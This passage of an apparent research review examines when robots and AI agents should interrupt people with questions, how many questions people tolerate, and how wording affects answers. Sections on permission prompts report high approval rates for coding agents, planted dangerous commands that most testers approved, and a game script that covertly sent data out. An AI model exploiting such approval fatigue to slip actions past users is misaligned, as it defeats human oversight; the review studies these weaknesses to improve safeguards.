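The model scored high on recorded data and improved the robot's timing, but nearly a third of the robot's interruptions still came at a bad moment. This was probably partly because the robot approached once the model had classified the person as free for only two and a half seconds. In a build lasting several minutes, one short run of errors was enough to trigger an approach.

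The robot's own work clearly benefited only when a person chose the moment, as participants then ignored fewer requests and started helping sooner. When the model chose, neither measure differed significantly from random timing. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that even imperfect awareness of interruptibility made the robot more efficient, but these results support that only for the near-perfect version, in which a person chose the moment. Participants in all three groups completed about the same total number of tasks, perhaps because they could put the robot off until they were ready.

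Opinions of the robot improved more readily than its efficiency. Participants rated the robot with the model well above the one with random timing, a significant difference. But several people in the model group praised the robot for things it did in every group, such as waiting silently at the table and moving its head. People's memories of the timing were also unreliable. One participant recalled no interruptions in the middle of a build, although there had been some.

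Even people don't fully agree about when someone is free. The experiment's two hidden operators took turns and had the same instructions. One never interrupted a build, while 9% of the other's interruptions came during one, mostly because that operator liked to approach just as the participant was finishing.

### Asking when help will make a difference

A robot can also time its requests according to its own situation. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each supervised Boston Dynamics' walking robot, Spot, as it explored an outdoor area. When it got stuck or went round in circles, they could guide it by placing a waypoint on a map. At the same time, they had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so every alert pulled them away from other work.

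Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it followed fixed thresholds, sending an alert when it had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. In the other, it used a learned policy to decide when to ask.

The policy is a neural network that takes as input the robot's recent speed, movement and progress, the time since the last alert, and a map of the immediate surroundings. It estimates the long-term results of asking for help now and of carrying on, and the robot takes the option with the higher estimate. The researchers trained it on simulated missions. The robot earned a reward for covering new ground and for each alert that led to a useful intervention. It lost a point for an alert if the help achieved nothing, or if nobody responded and the robot got moving by itself.

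During training, the network also had to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after help. These predictions do not trigger alerts, but learning to make them helps the network detect the signs that matter for the decision. The alerts clustered in cases where the robot was unlikely to progress alone but help was likely to work. A robot was therefore less likely to call when it was stuck in a place where a waypoint would not free it.

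Simulations suggest that both parts of the design contributed. With simulated novices helping, the full policy explored an average of 217 square metres, compared with 199 for the same kind of network without the two extra predictions. A simple rule, which asked for help whenever predicted solo progress was low but the predicted benefit of help was not, explored 205.

With real people, the averages were as follows.

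| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy led to 14% more ground explored and 37% fewer alerts than the fixed thresholds, and people found the session less demanding. The differences in recovery time and trust were not significant, and people rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful. Most participants were novices, so experienced operators might gain less. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of better timing from that of fewer alerts.

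Workload was highest when the robot never asked for anything. Without alerts, people had to keep checking the map in case the robot was in trouble. Iqbal and Bailey cite a similar finding that people preferred to keep office notifications, despite the interruptions, rather than check for news themselves.

The policy had no information about whether the supervisor was busy, which may have been an advantage for this job. Participants told Jiang and colleagues that alerts were most helpful when they were absorbed in checking photographs, because they were then least likely to notice that the robot had stopped. A system that waited for them to look free would have held back the alerts they most needed. The desk owner's situation is different because nothing bad happens to the sheet of paper while the robot waits.

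## How many questions will people answer before they tire or stop?

Good timing makes a single question less disruptive, but the desk robot has a dozen doubtful sheets to ask about, and its owner may lose patience before it has asked about them all. The number of questions people will put up with varies too much from one situation to another for a designer to build in a fixed limit of, say, ten.

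### Shoppers who could stop at any time

Developers of question-asking search systems have often tested them on simulated users, who answer every question correctly. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, tested one on real people. Each participant chose a familiar category of Amazon products and read the description of one product in it. The product then disappeared from the screen, and the system tried to find it by asking whether particular features were relevant. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer they saw pictures of the 16 most likely products along with the next question, and they could stop at any time.

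The system chooses the question that comes closest to dividing the likely products in half. With perfect answers, seven such questions can pick out one product from 128, and eleven can pick out one from 2,048. A wrong answer makes the right product look less likely, and the system then needs more questions to find it. Zou and colleagues therefore tested two versions on separate groups. One used the correct answer regardless of what the person had said, and the other used the person's own answers, including mistakes.

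| | Correct answers used | Person's own answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Questions answered per product (average) | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product (median) | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Answers that contradicted the product description | 17% | 12% |
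| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |
| Would use such a system in future | 61% | 40% |

The paper's abstract presents the two averages as the number of questions people are willing to answer, "but not many more than that". The averages are a poor measure of willingness. Most people in the first group stopped because they had found the product, so we don't know how many more questions they would have answered. The second group answered nearly twice as many because their mistakes made the search longer. They also liked the system less. In the exit questionnaire, about half of the first group said they would be willing to answer 6 to 10 questions, although individuals had answered anywhere from 2 to 48.

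About one in seven people gave up from tiredness when the search went well, and about one in three did when it went badly. The second group had answered more questions and also seen less progress, so the experiment can't show whether the questions or the lack of progress tired them.

In the first group, 98% of people called the questions easy, and a typical answer took about five seconds. People still got 12% to 17% of their answers wrong, even though they had just read about the product. A small set of questions was answered wrongly almost every time, perhaps because those questions were ambiguous. If mistakes had instead occurred at random at a rate of 12%, only about 40% of runs of seven answers would have been free of them. The error rate stayed roughly level as the questioning went on, which suggests that people did not become much more careless, though those who tired of the questions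 had already dropped out.

The participants were paid crowd workers looking for a product the researchers had assigned, and they had no search box or filters to use instead. Real shoppers might stop answering sooner because they have other ways to search, or keep going longer because they want the product.

### A robot that asks at every turn

The shoppers' answers brought them closer to what they were looking for, but a person who answers a robot's learning queries waits longer for any benefit. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) asked 24 people to teach a humanoid robot named Simon simple concepts, such as "house", a pink triangle above a square. The teacher arranged two paper shapes on a table and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking whether they did.

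Everyone taught Simon in four modes. In the passive mode, Simon never asked anything. In the second, it made a request after every example the teacher labelled, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" In the third, it made a request only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80% of the possible pairs of shapes could teach it nothing new. In the fourth, it made a request only when the teacher said "Do you have any questions?" Teachers were free to ignore any request.

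Simon learned more accurately, and from fewer examples, in all three modes that allowed questions than in the passive mode, where only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. But the three questioning modes did not differ significantly from one another, so there was no sign that Simon learned more by asking a question at every turn than by asking occasionally. The questions didn't save the teachers time either, partly because the teachers often carried on after Simon had learned the concept.

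People rated Simon as more intelligent when it asked questions. On average, they also rated all three questioning modes as more enjoyable than the passive mode, which one teacher called "very dull". The paper reports a significant difference in enjoyment only for the mode in which Simon waited for an invitation.

People disagreed about the constant stream of questions. One found it "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others complained that Simon bombarded them with questions or reduced them to a minor role. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), the average rating for this mode was 4.46, which is close to equal control. People felt significantly more in charge in every other mode.

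When Simon asked only under certain conditions, some teachers were confused because its questions seemed to come at random. The mode in which teachers invited questions drew the fewest complaints, mostly that it took longer and that they forgot to invite questions. Between these two modes, two thirds preferred to invite the questions, and a third preferred to let Simon decide because that took less effort. With only 24 people, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time even if people in general were evenly divided. This is therefore weak evidence that most people want to control the questions, though preferences clearly differ.

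People answered the largest share of Simon's questions when it asked at every turn, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share when it asked fewer. One likely reason is that Simon could request a change to only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask for a pair it had already learned on the way to a useful one. These requests made up a larger share of its questions in the other two modes. Some teachers noticed and tested Simon on the pair, and it answered correctly. Teachers who had led the session from the start may also have been reluctant to hand over control later.

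The comparison has two weaknesses. The passive mode always came first, so people had more practice by the time Simon began asking questions. The researchers also used a different concept for each mode, and many teachers said a mode was easier when its concept was more intuitive.

### Choosing questions that are easier on the teacher

Simon chose its questions for what it could learn from the answers. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (2019), Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki argue that choosing questions this way can make the teacher's job harder, and that a teacher who slows down or makes more mistakes gives worse training. A desk robot that always asked about the item it was least sure of might ask about a receipt, then a cable, then another receipt, when the owner would find it easier to deal with the receipts together.

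Racca and colleagues tested three ways of choosing questions with 26 people and a small humanoid robot called NAO: standard uncertainty sampling, a method that tried to minimise the teacher's workload by taking the flow of the questions into account, and a hybrid of the two. The researchers judged the hybrid a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing. Racca's doctoral dissertation, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), which includes this experiment, reports that the choice of method also affected people's error rates and response times. Ten questions in a sensible order could therefore be less tiring than seven that jump about, so a robot that only counts its questions could misjudge how tiring they are.

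### Phones that ask several times a day

The best randomised evidence on how often people will tolerate questions comes from experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day to answer questions about their mood or activities. Researchers can randomly assign people to receive more or fewer prompts, with more or fewer questions in each, and compare the groups to see whether people mind the number of interruptions, the number of questions at each one, or both. The volunteers have agreed to answer, usually for money, so they probably tolerate more questions than the users of an assistant would.

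Eisele, Vachon and colleagues varied questionnaire length and frequency separately in *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*. For two weeks, 163 students received questionnaires of 30 or 60 items three, six or nine times a day. The longer questionnaire raised students' reported burden by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. It also lowered the estimated chance of completing a questionnaire, from 89% to 84% for a woman who received three a day. The number of questionnaires a day had no significant effect on either measure. These results suggest that 180 questions a day are easier to bear as six short questionnaires than as three long ones.

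But the students' pay rose with the number of prompts, from 40 euros for three a day to 80 euros for nine, and not with the length of the questionnaire. The higher pay may have made the extra prompts seem less of a burden.

*The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* (Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke, 2021) reports the opposite result with equal pay for both groups. In the first experiment, 313 students received either three or nine prompts a day for a week. Average burden, again on a seven-point scale, was 2.01 with three prompts and 2.56 with nine. In the second, 282 students answered either 33 or 82 items three times a day for two weeks. The longer questionnaire took almost four minutes instead of under two, but burden did not differ significantly (2.51 against 2.40).

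Pay could explain why only one of the two teams found an effect of frequency. An earlier trial by Stone and colleagues, which both papers cite, also found that pain patients felt more burdened when they received more prompts. So frequent prompts probably bother people unless something, such as pay, compensates for them.

The effect of length is less certain. Students had 45 minutes to open each questionnaire in Hasselhorn and colleagues' second experiment, but 90 seconds in Eisele and colleagues' experiment. The researchers suggest this is one reason length affected completion in one study and not in the other. It might also explain the difference in burden, since four minutes of questions are less of a nuisance if they can wait until the end of a conversation.

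People who felt more burdened did not necessarily answer less. In the first of Hasselhorn and colleagues' experiments, students completed 71% of the questionnaires when they received three a day and 68% when they received nine, which was not a significant difference. Tripling the prompts therefore raised the number of completed questionnaires from about two a day to about six. In *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Businelle, Hébert and colleagues (2024) sent 411 American adults two or four prompts a day for four weeks, with 15 or 25 questions each. They also found no effect on completion, and participants completed 84% of the questionnaires overall.

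Response rates are therefore a poor guide to how much people mind being asked, at least when they are paid to respond. An assistant's designer could see users answering nearly every question and not realise that they were getting more annoyed.

People can be asked questions much more often when each one takes almost no effort to answer. In *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)*, Ponnada, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave young adults a smartwatch that showed single questions, such as "Feeling stressed now?", about 62 times a day. The wearer could answer with one tap, ignore the question until it disappeared after 20 seconds, or silence the watch for an hour. This schedule ran for up to 270 days, or nearly 17,000 prompts. On separate days, the same people received hourly phone surveys of 18 to 23 questions.

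Ponnada and colleagues analysed data from 177 people, who were more likely to answer prompts on the watch than on the phone and found the watch less of a burden. The difference in response was largest among people whom staff had removed from the phone surveys for answering too few of them. These people were 2.25 times as likely to answer a prompt on the watch as on the phone.

The watch interrupted people about four times as often as the phone but asked far fewer questions. At three to four seconds per answer, the watch's 62 questions took about three or four minutes a day, while the phone could ask around 300 questions a day. People may have preferred the watch because each interruption was short or because they had less to answer overall, and the experiment can't tell which. Still, some people accepted dozens of interruptions a day for months, so no low limit applies to everyone.

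### Why a fixed limit fails

A limit of ten questions would have stopped the search early for at least half of the shoppers whose own answers guided the system. On the watch, users would have reached that limit within three hours of waking. An interruption budget, which caps the questions an agent may ask in one task, can still prevent the most excessive questioning, but the right cap depends on the task and the person.

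People probably tolerate more questions when they are making progress and the questions are relevant. Shoppers more often gave up because of tiredness or irrelevant questions when the search was going badly, and Simon's teachers tended to decline requests that taught it nothing. But neither experiment varied progress or relevance while keeping everything else the same, so we can't say how many more questions people would answer because of either.

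There is less evidence on whether people will answer more questions when the stakes are higher. The shoppers had little to gain from finding an assigned product, and none of these experiments compared important decisions with trivial ones. The closest evidence is a review of mental health research, cited by Businelle and colleagues, in which studies that paid people more had higher completion rates. It seems reasonable to expect people to answer more questions when booking a flight than when choosing a song, but that is a guess.

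Letting people start the exchange has drawbacks too. In *Perceived Burden and Response Rates of Ecological Momentary Assessment for Daily Stress*, a student thesis, people rated reports they had to start themselves as more burdensome than those the phone prompted. They had to remember to make these reports, just as Simon's teachers had to remember to invite questions. They were also reporting stress, which may itself make questions harder to bear. *Momentary Factors and Study Characteristics Associated With Participant Burden and Protocol Adherence* found that people felt more burdened by surveys when their stress had risen since the day before and when their mood was more depressed. The number of questions a person will tolerate may therefore change from day to day.

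Tolerance can also change as people get used to the questions. Average burden stayed about the same over the two weeks of Eisele and colleagues' experiment, but individual experiences differed. In interviews afterwards, some students said the questions had become boring, while others said they had got used to the prompts.

Everyone in these experiments could refuse to answer. The shoppers could stop, Simon's teachers could ignore its requests, and people could let a prompt on their phone or watch expire. The results may not apply to permission prompts that hold up the work until the person responds.

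The desk robot could put all twelve doubtful sheets in one pile and tell the owner it has questions. The owner could then choose when to start, see the pile shrink and stop at any point. But the pile might still be there in the evening, just as McFarlane's players left more puzzles undone when they could put them off.

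## Do people answer less carefully when they are asked again and again?

The desk owner who says "yes, fine" to every sheet is still answering, so a robot that only counts replies would not detect the problem. Repetition doesn't always make answers worse. The shoppers in the product search, for example, did not become much more error-prone as the questions went on, but the right answer changed from one question to the next. People can usually answer a permission prompt correctly without reading it, because the right answer is nearly always yes.

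### Habituation, satisficing and rare cases

Habituation is a decline in attention to a repeated message. A classic example is how people respond to the security warning a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity, sometimes for a harmless reason such as an expired certificate. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a 2021 review, describes research in which most people paid less attention to these warnings if they saw them often. In another experiment in the review, the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

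People don't need to reread a message they remember, so faster reading is harmless until a new message looks like an old one. Someone who has approved thirty harmless commands in the same kind of box may react to the familiar box and overlook the new command in it. This is probably not deliberate. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, describe weaker neural and behavioural responses to repeated warnings. According to the review, activity in the brain's visual areas drops as early as the second showing.

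Satisficing means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in the early 1990s. To answer a question well, a person has to work out what it means, search their memory, form a judgement and match it to the options. People who satisfice rush these steps or skip some, especially when a question is hard or they no longer care about the survey. In one experiment, Krosnick and Duane Alwin had people choose the most important qualities in a child from a printed list. People chose a quality more often when it was near the top, presumably because they stopped once they had found enough acceptable ones.

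Satisficing can also distort research on careless approval. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who use AI coding agents, programs that write code and run commands for a developer. Pilot participants took about 24 minutes to complete the questionnaire. The researchers discarded 251 submissions that took less than 13 minutes and a few with other signs of carelessness, such as the same rating for every item in five blocks of questions. Some of the fast submissions may have come from bots or from people who only wanted the six-dollar payment.

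People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In the classic experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage scans. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that their miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of scans as when they appeared in 50%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in the laboratory can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

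People who miss rare targets can often still recognise them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. Wanting more evidence when targets are rare can be sensible. Suppose a command has an odd feature that is ten times as common in dangerous commands as in safe ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, a command with this feature has a 91% chance of being dangerous. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, the chance is 9%. Approving it is then the better choice unless a missed danger would be more than about ten times as bad as a needless refusal. A deleted database may be far worse than that, in which case a person who goes by the odds alone will approve too many commands.

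In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appears only when people learn after each attempt whether they were right. Someone answering permission prompts gets a rough version of this feedback, because the agent usually carries on without a problem after each approval. But the experiments mostly involve scanning pictures for a few seconds, so applying their results to reading commands is an extrapolation.

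The effect is hard to remove. Making people wait before responding did not eliminate it, and showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at yet did not help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with planted targets. Their 102 participants looked for a T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with known answers and told people the result after each, people found more Ts in the ordinary trials. Later experiments suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets of the same kind.

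Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags to train and monitor screeners. An assistant could similarly show users fake dangerous commands, but each one would be another interruption.

### Nearly every prompt gets a yes

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

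Amazon's figures for its own coding agent, Kiro, are almost the same (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). In one week of sessions in the command-line version, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command). Users approved 97.1% of the requests, refusing about one in 34.

The approval rate alone can't show whether anyone read the prompts, because it also depends on how many requests deserved a refusal. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, f is the share of safe requests that a person refuses, and m is the share of dangerous requests that the person approves, then the approval rate is

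A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + pm

A careful person and a careless one can approve requests at the same rate. Suppose that one request in a hundred is dangerous. A careful person who refuses every dangerous request and 2% of the safe ones, perhaps because they would rather do those steps another way, approves 97.0% of requests. A careless person who approves every dangerous request and refuses 3% of the safe ones also approves 97.0%. Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it still takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex.

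The figures also leave out many of the people who dislike prompts most. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 13.4% of the Kiro sessions started that way. Someone who turns off the prompts in effect approves every later action without seeing it, but the approval rate doesn't include those actions.

### Planting a dangerous command

Researchers need requests whose right answer they already know to measure care directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

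By that point the testers were refusing dangerous commands almost as rarely as ordinary Claude Code users refuse prompts of any kind (3%). Habituation, satisficing and the prevalence effect could each produce this fall, but so could a difference between the testers who saw the planted command early and those who saw it late. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures don't show how any one person's responses changed. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

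Repetition cannot explain most of the approvals, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic describes the participants as professional testers, but its chart caption, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, calls them developers, so it is unclear how well they knew such commands. Others may have seen the danger and not minded, because the project was not their own and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. People would probably protect their own files more carefully.

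Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the post announces that an automated check will replace most of these prompts by default. An independent repeat would be valuable. Still, the true rate in ordinary work would have to be several times higher than 13.6% for prompts to look like a dependable safeguard. An agent gains less from asking when the answers are less reliable.

People did much better in a browser game in which they approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026) analysed over 40,000 plays in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught about two thirds of them. They also blocked many safe commands, including the routine deletion of old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more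 than a fifth of the safe commands.

The game's players expected threats and saw them constantly, while Anthropic's testers encountered one without warning. The gap between the two results is consistent with the prevalence effect. But the players also knew what they were looking for and saw different commands, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from prevalence. Within the game, players missed more threats towards the end of a run, possibly because they were tired or rushing to finish before time ran out.

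Players approved some dangerous commands because the prompt itself didn't show the danger. They missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, but 65% of players approved "npm run analyze", although the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Even a careful reader would have approved it if they had read only the prompt.

### Do fewer prompts make people more careful?

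*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that repetition is the main problem and that cutting the number of prompts would help. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a 25-dollar lounge pass.

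One group was asked to approve every action. In a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participants to decide. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| | Asked about everything | Automated reviewer first | Own rules first |
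|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person (average) | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved, when a prompt asked about them | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who had to answer the most prompts approved the smallest share of the excessive actions. The group with the automated reviewer answered fewer prompts, and seven of its ten prompts concerned excessive actions, yet it did no better. The people who set their own rules mostly chose "ask" and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test this.

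This evidence is limited. Eighteen prompts in about ten minutes may be too few for habituation to matter much. People who set their own rules were prompted only about the kinds of action they had marked "ask", and some of them joined after random assignment had ended. Not every approval was a mistake, either. People who were asked about everything clearly told the requests apart, even if they allowed more than the task required. In that group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which it had no instructions to do, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

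### Carelessness in some places and care in others

Developers also say they check some requests more carefully than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and surveyed others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% approved by default. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster.

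In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of 203 users of coding agents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. This figure may overstate how careless people are, since it includes anyone who lets the agent use the internet freely but reads every deletion command. For single types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

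People who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving an agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who reported none (43%). That association remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more. All of this is self-reported, and people may not notice how little they read.

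Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest.

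Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the change does not look like general leniency. It could still be justified if the agents' code improved, but Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. Better code would also lead to fewer comments, because reviewers would find fewer faults. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but their data fit almost as well with reviewers learning to trust the agents for good reason.

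### Plans and single commands

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. So they have not formed a habit of approving everything the agent proposes.

Part of the gap probably comes from the requests themselves. A plan contains many choices, and a user who dislikes one may reject the whole plan just to get a revised version. A command to run the tests gives the user much less to disagree with. The gap between 39% and 97% therefore doesn't prove that people read plans carefully or that they ignore commands.

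But a plan is also easier to judge. It describes the work in terms of what the user wants, whereas a command may make sense only to someone who knows what the agent is doing at that moment. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of people said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal the first kind of problem. It also usually comes before the work starts, when the user loses less by stopping to read, and one plan can cover dozens of later actions.

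This suggests asking about the plan first and saving permission prompts for actions that depart from it or would be hard to undo. Those prompts are still needed after someone approves a plan, because a sensible plan to "analyse the build" could still lead to the script that sent data to an outside server. None of these studies compared approving a plan with approving the same work as a string of commands, so the benefit is only a plausible guess.

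## How should a question be worded to be easy to answer well?

A user can judge a plan more easily than a command partly because the plan describes the work in familiar terms. The desk robot can also choose how to word its questions. Holding the pencilled sheet, it could ask "Is this rubbish?", "Where do printouts go?" or "Does it matter if a printout has notes on it?" They take about equally long to say, but the owner may have to think harder about some, and the robot learns more from some than others.

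### Labels, demonstrations and features

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, divided the questions a robot can ask while learning a skill into three types. In a label query, the robot carries out the movement and asks whether it was right ("Can I pour salt like this?"). In a demonstration query, it sets up a starting position and asks the person to show it the movement from there ("Can you show me how to pour salt from here?"). In a feature query, it asks about the task in general, such as whether some detail matters ("Can I pour salt from any height?"). These examples come from Georgia Tech (2012), where the two researchers worked.

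To see which types of question people ask themselves when learning, Cakmak and Thomaz had 12 people learn four simple tasks, such as building a "sandwich" from coloured circles. Each person watched videos of two demonstrations, asked the experimenter at least three questions, and then did the task. They asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. People could replay the videos whenever they liked, which may be why they rarely asked for another demonstration.

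Most feature queries tested a specific idea, such as whether a circle had to be green, and only 10% asked openly what was allowed. People also showed what they meant by handling or pointing at something in about 62% of all questions. One person gripped a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered.

In the second experiment, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, the humanoid robot that had earlier learned about paper shapes. After two demonstrations of a skill, Simon asked two scripted questions of one type. At the end, they ranked the three types of question.

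| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Pouring cereal | Adding salt | Pouring a soft drink |
| People who ranked it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who ranked it least smart | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| People who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| People who ranked it hardest to answer | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Average time for Simon to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Average time for the person to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

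Thirteen people, 72% of the group, ranked feature queries smartest, and that ranking is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking for ease could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Answer times differed more clearly, with demonstration queries taking by far the longest because the person had to repeat the whole movement. The average time for feature queries includes a few people who did not understand the question at first, none of them native English speakers. Without those cases, it falls to 4.1 seconds.

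Label queries were the quickest to answer, but the person also had to watch Simon perform the movement. Counting both parts, label and feature queries each took about 17 seconds. An owner who has stopped writing loses the whole 17 seconds, so the answer time alone understates how long a label query interrupts them.

The experiment always paired each type of query with the same skill, so participants may partly have been ranking the skills. Simon also did not learn from the answers, so the experiment could not show which type of query helps a robot learn most, and the participants disagreed about this.

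With a feature query, the desk robot could learn what to do with a dozen sheets from one answer about handwritten notes. But it has to express the feature in terms its owner understands, which Cakmak and Thomaz consider the hardest part to automate. Instead of describing the angle of its hand about an axis, Simon demonstrated it by holding the bottle and asked, "Should I keep this orientation at the start?"

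### Comparisons that people can answer

A robot can also show someone two ways of doing a task and ask which is better, but the comparison that is most useful in theory may be impossible for a person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that needs to know how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be right. Asking "4.9 or 5.1?" would split the range in half, but nobody could tell the two movements apart.

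Robots ask such questions when they choose them by a popular method called volume removal. It looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most possible preferences, and its score depends only on how evenly the robot expects the answers to split. Bıyık and colleagues used information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the person's preferences were known)

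H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome known in advance has 0. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew exactly what the person liked, which is high when the person finds it hard to choose. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

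Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer slow or fast movements, and compares two questions. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| | "4.9 or 5.1?" | "2 or 8?" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an owner who likes slow movements picks the slower one | 52% | 95% |
| Chance that an owner who likes fast movements picks the faster one | 52% | 95% |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
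| Uncertainty left if it knew the owner's preference | 0.999 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Information gain | 0.001 bits | 0.714 bits |
| Volume removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Volume removal can't distinguish between the two questions, because the robot predicts an even split of answers to both. But the answer to the first would be almost random, so the robot would learn almost nothing from it. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical movements always gets the highest possible volume removal score. The method has worked in practice only because the computer's search for the best question usually stops at one with a lower score that is more useful.

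They then tested the methods on people. Fifteen worked with a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 worked with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. Volume removal produced several pairs of movements that people could not tell apart. After the simulations, people watched what each method had learned and preferred the behaviour learned through information gain, so the easier questions did not lead to worse learning.

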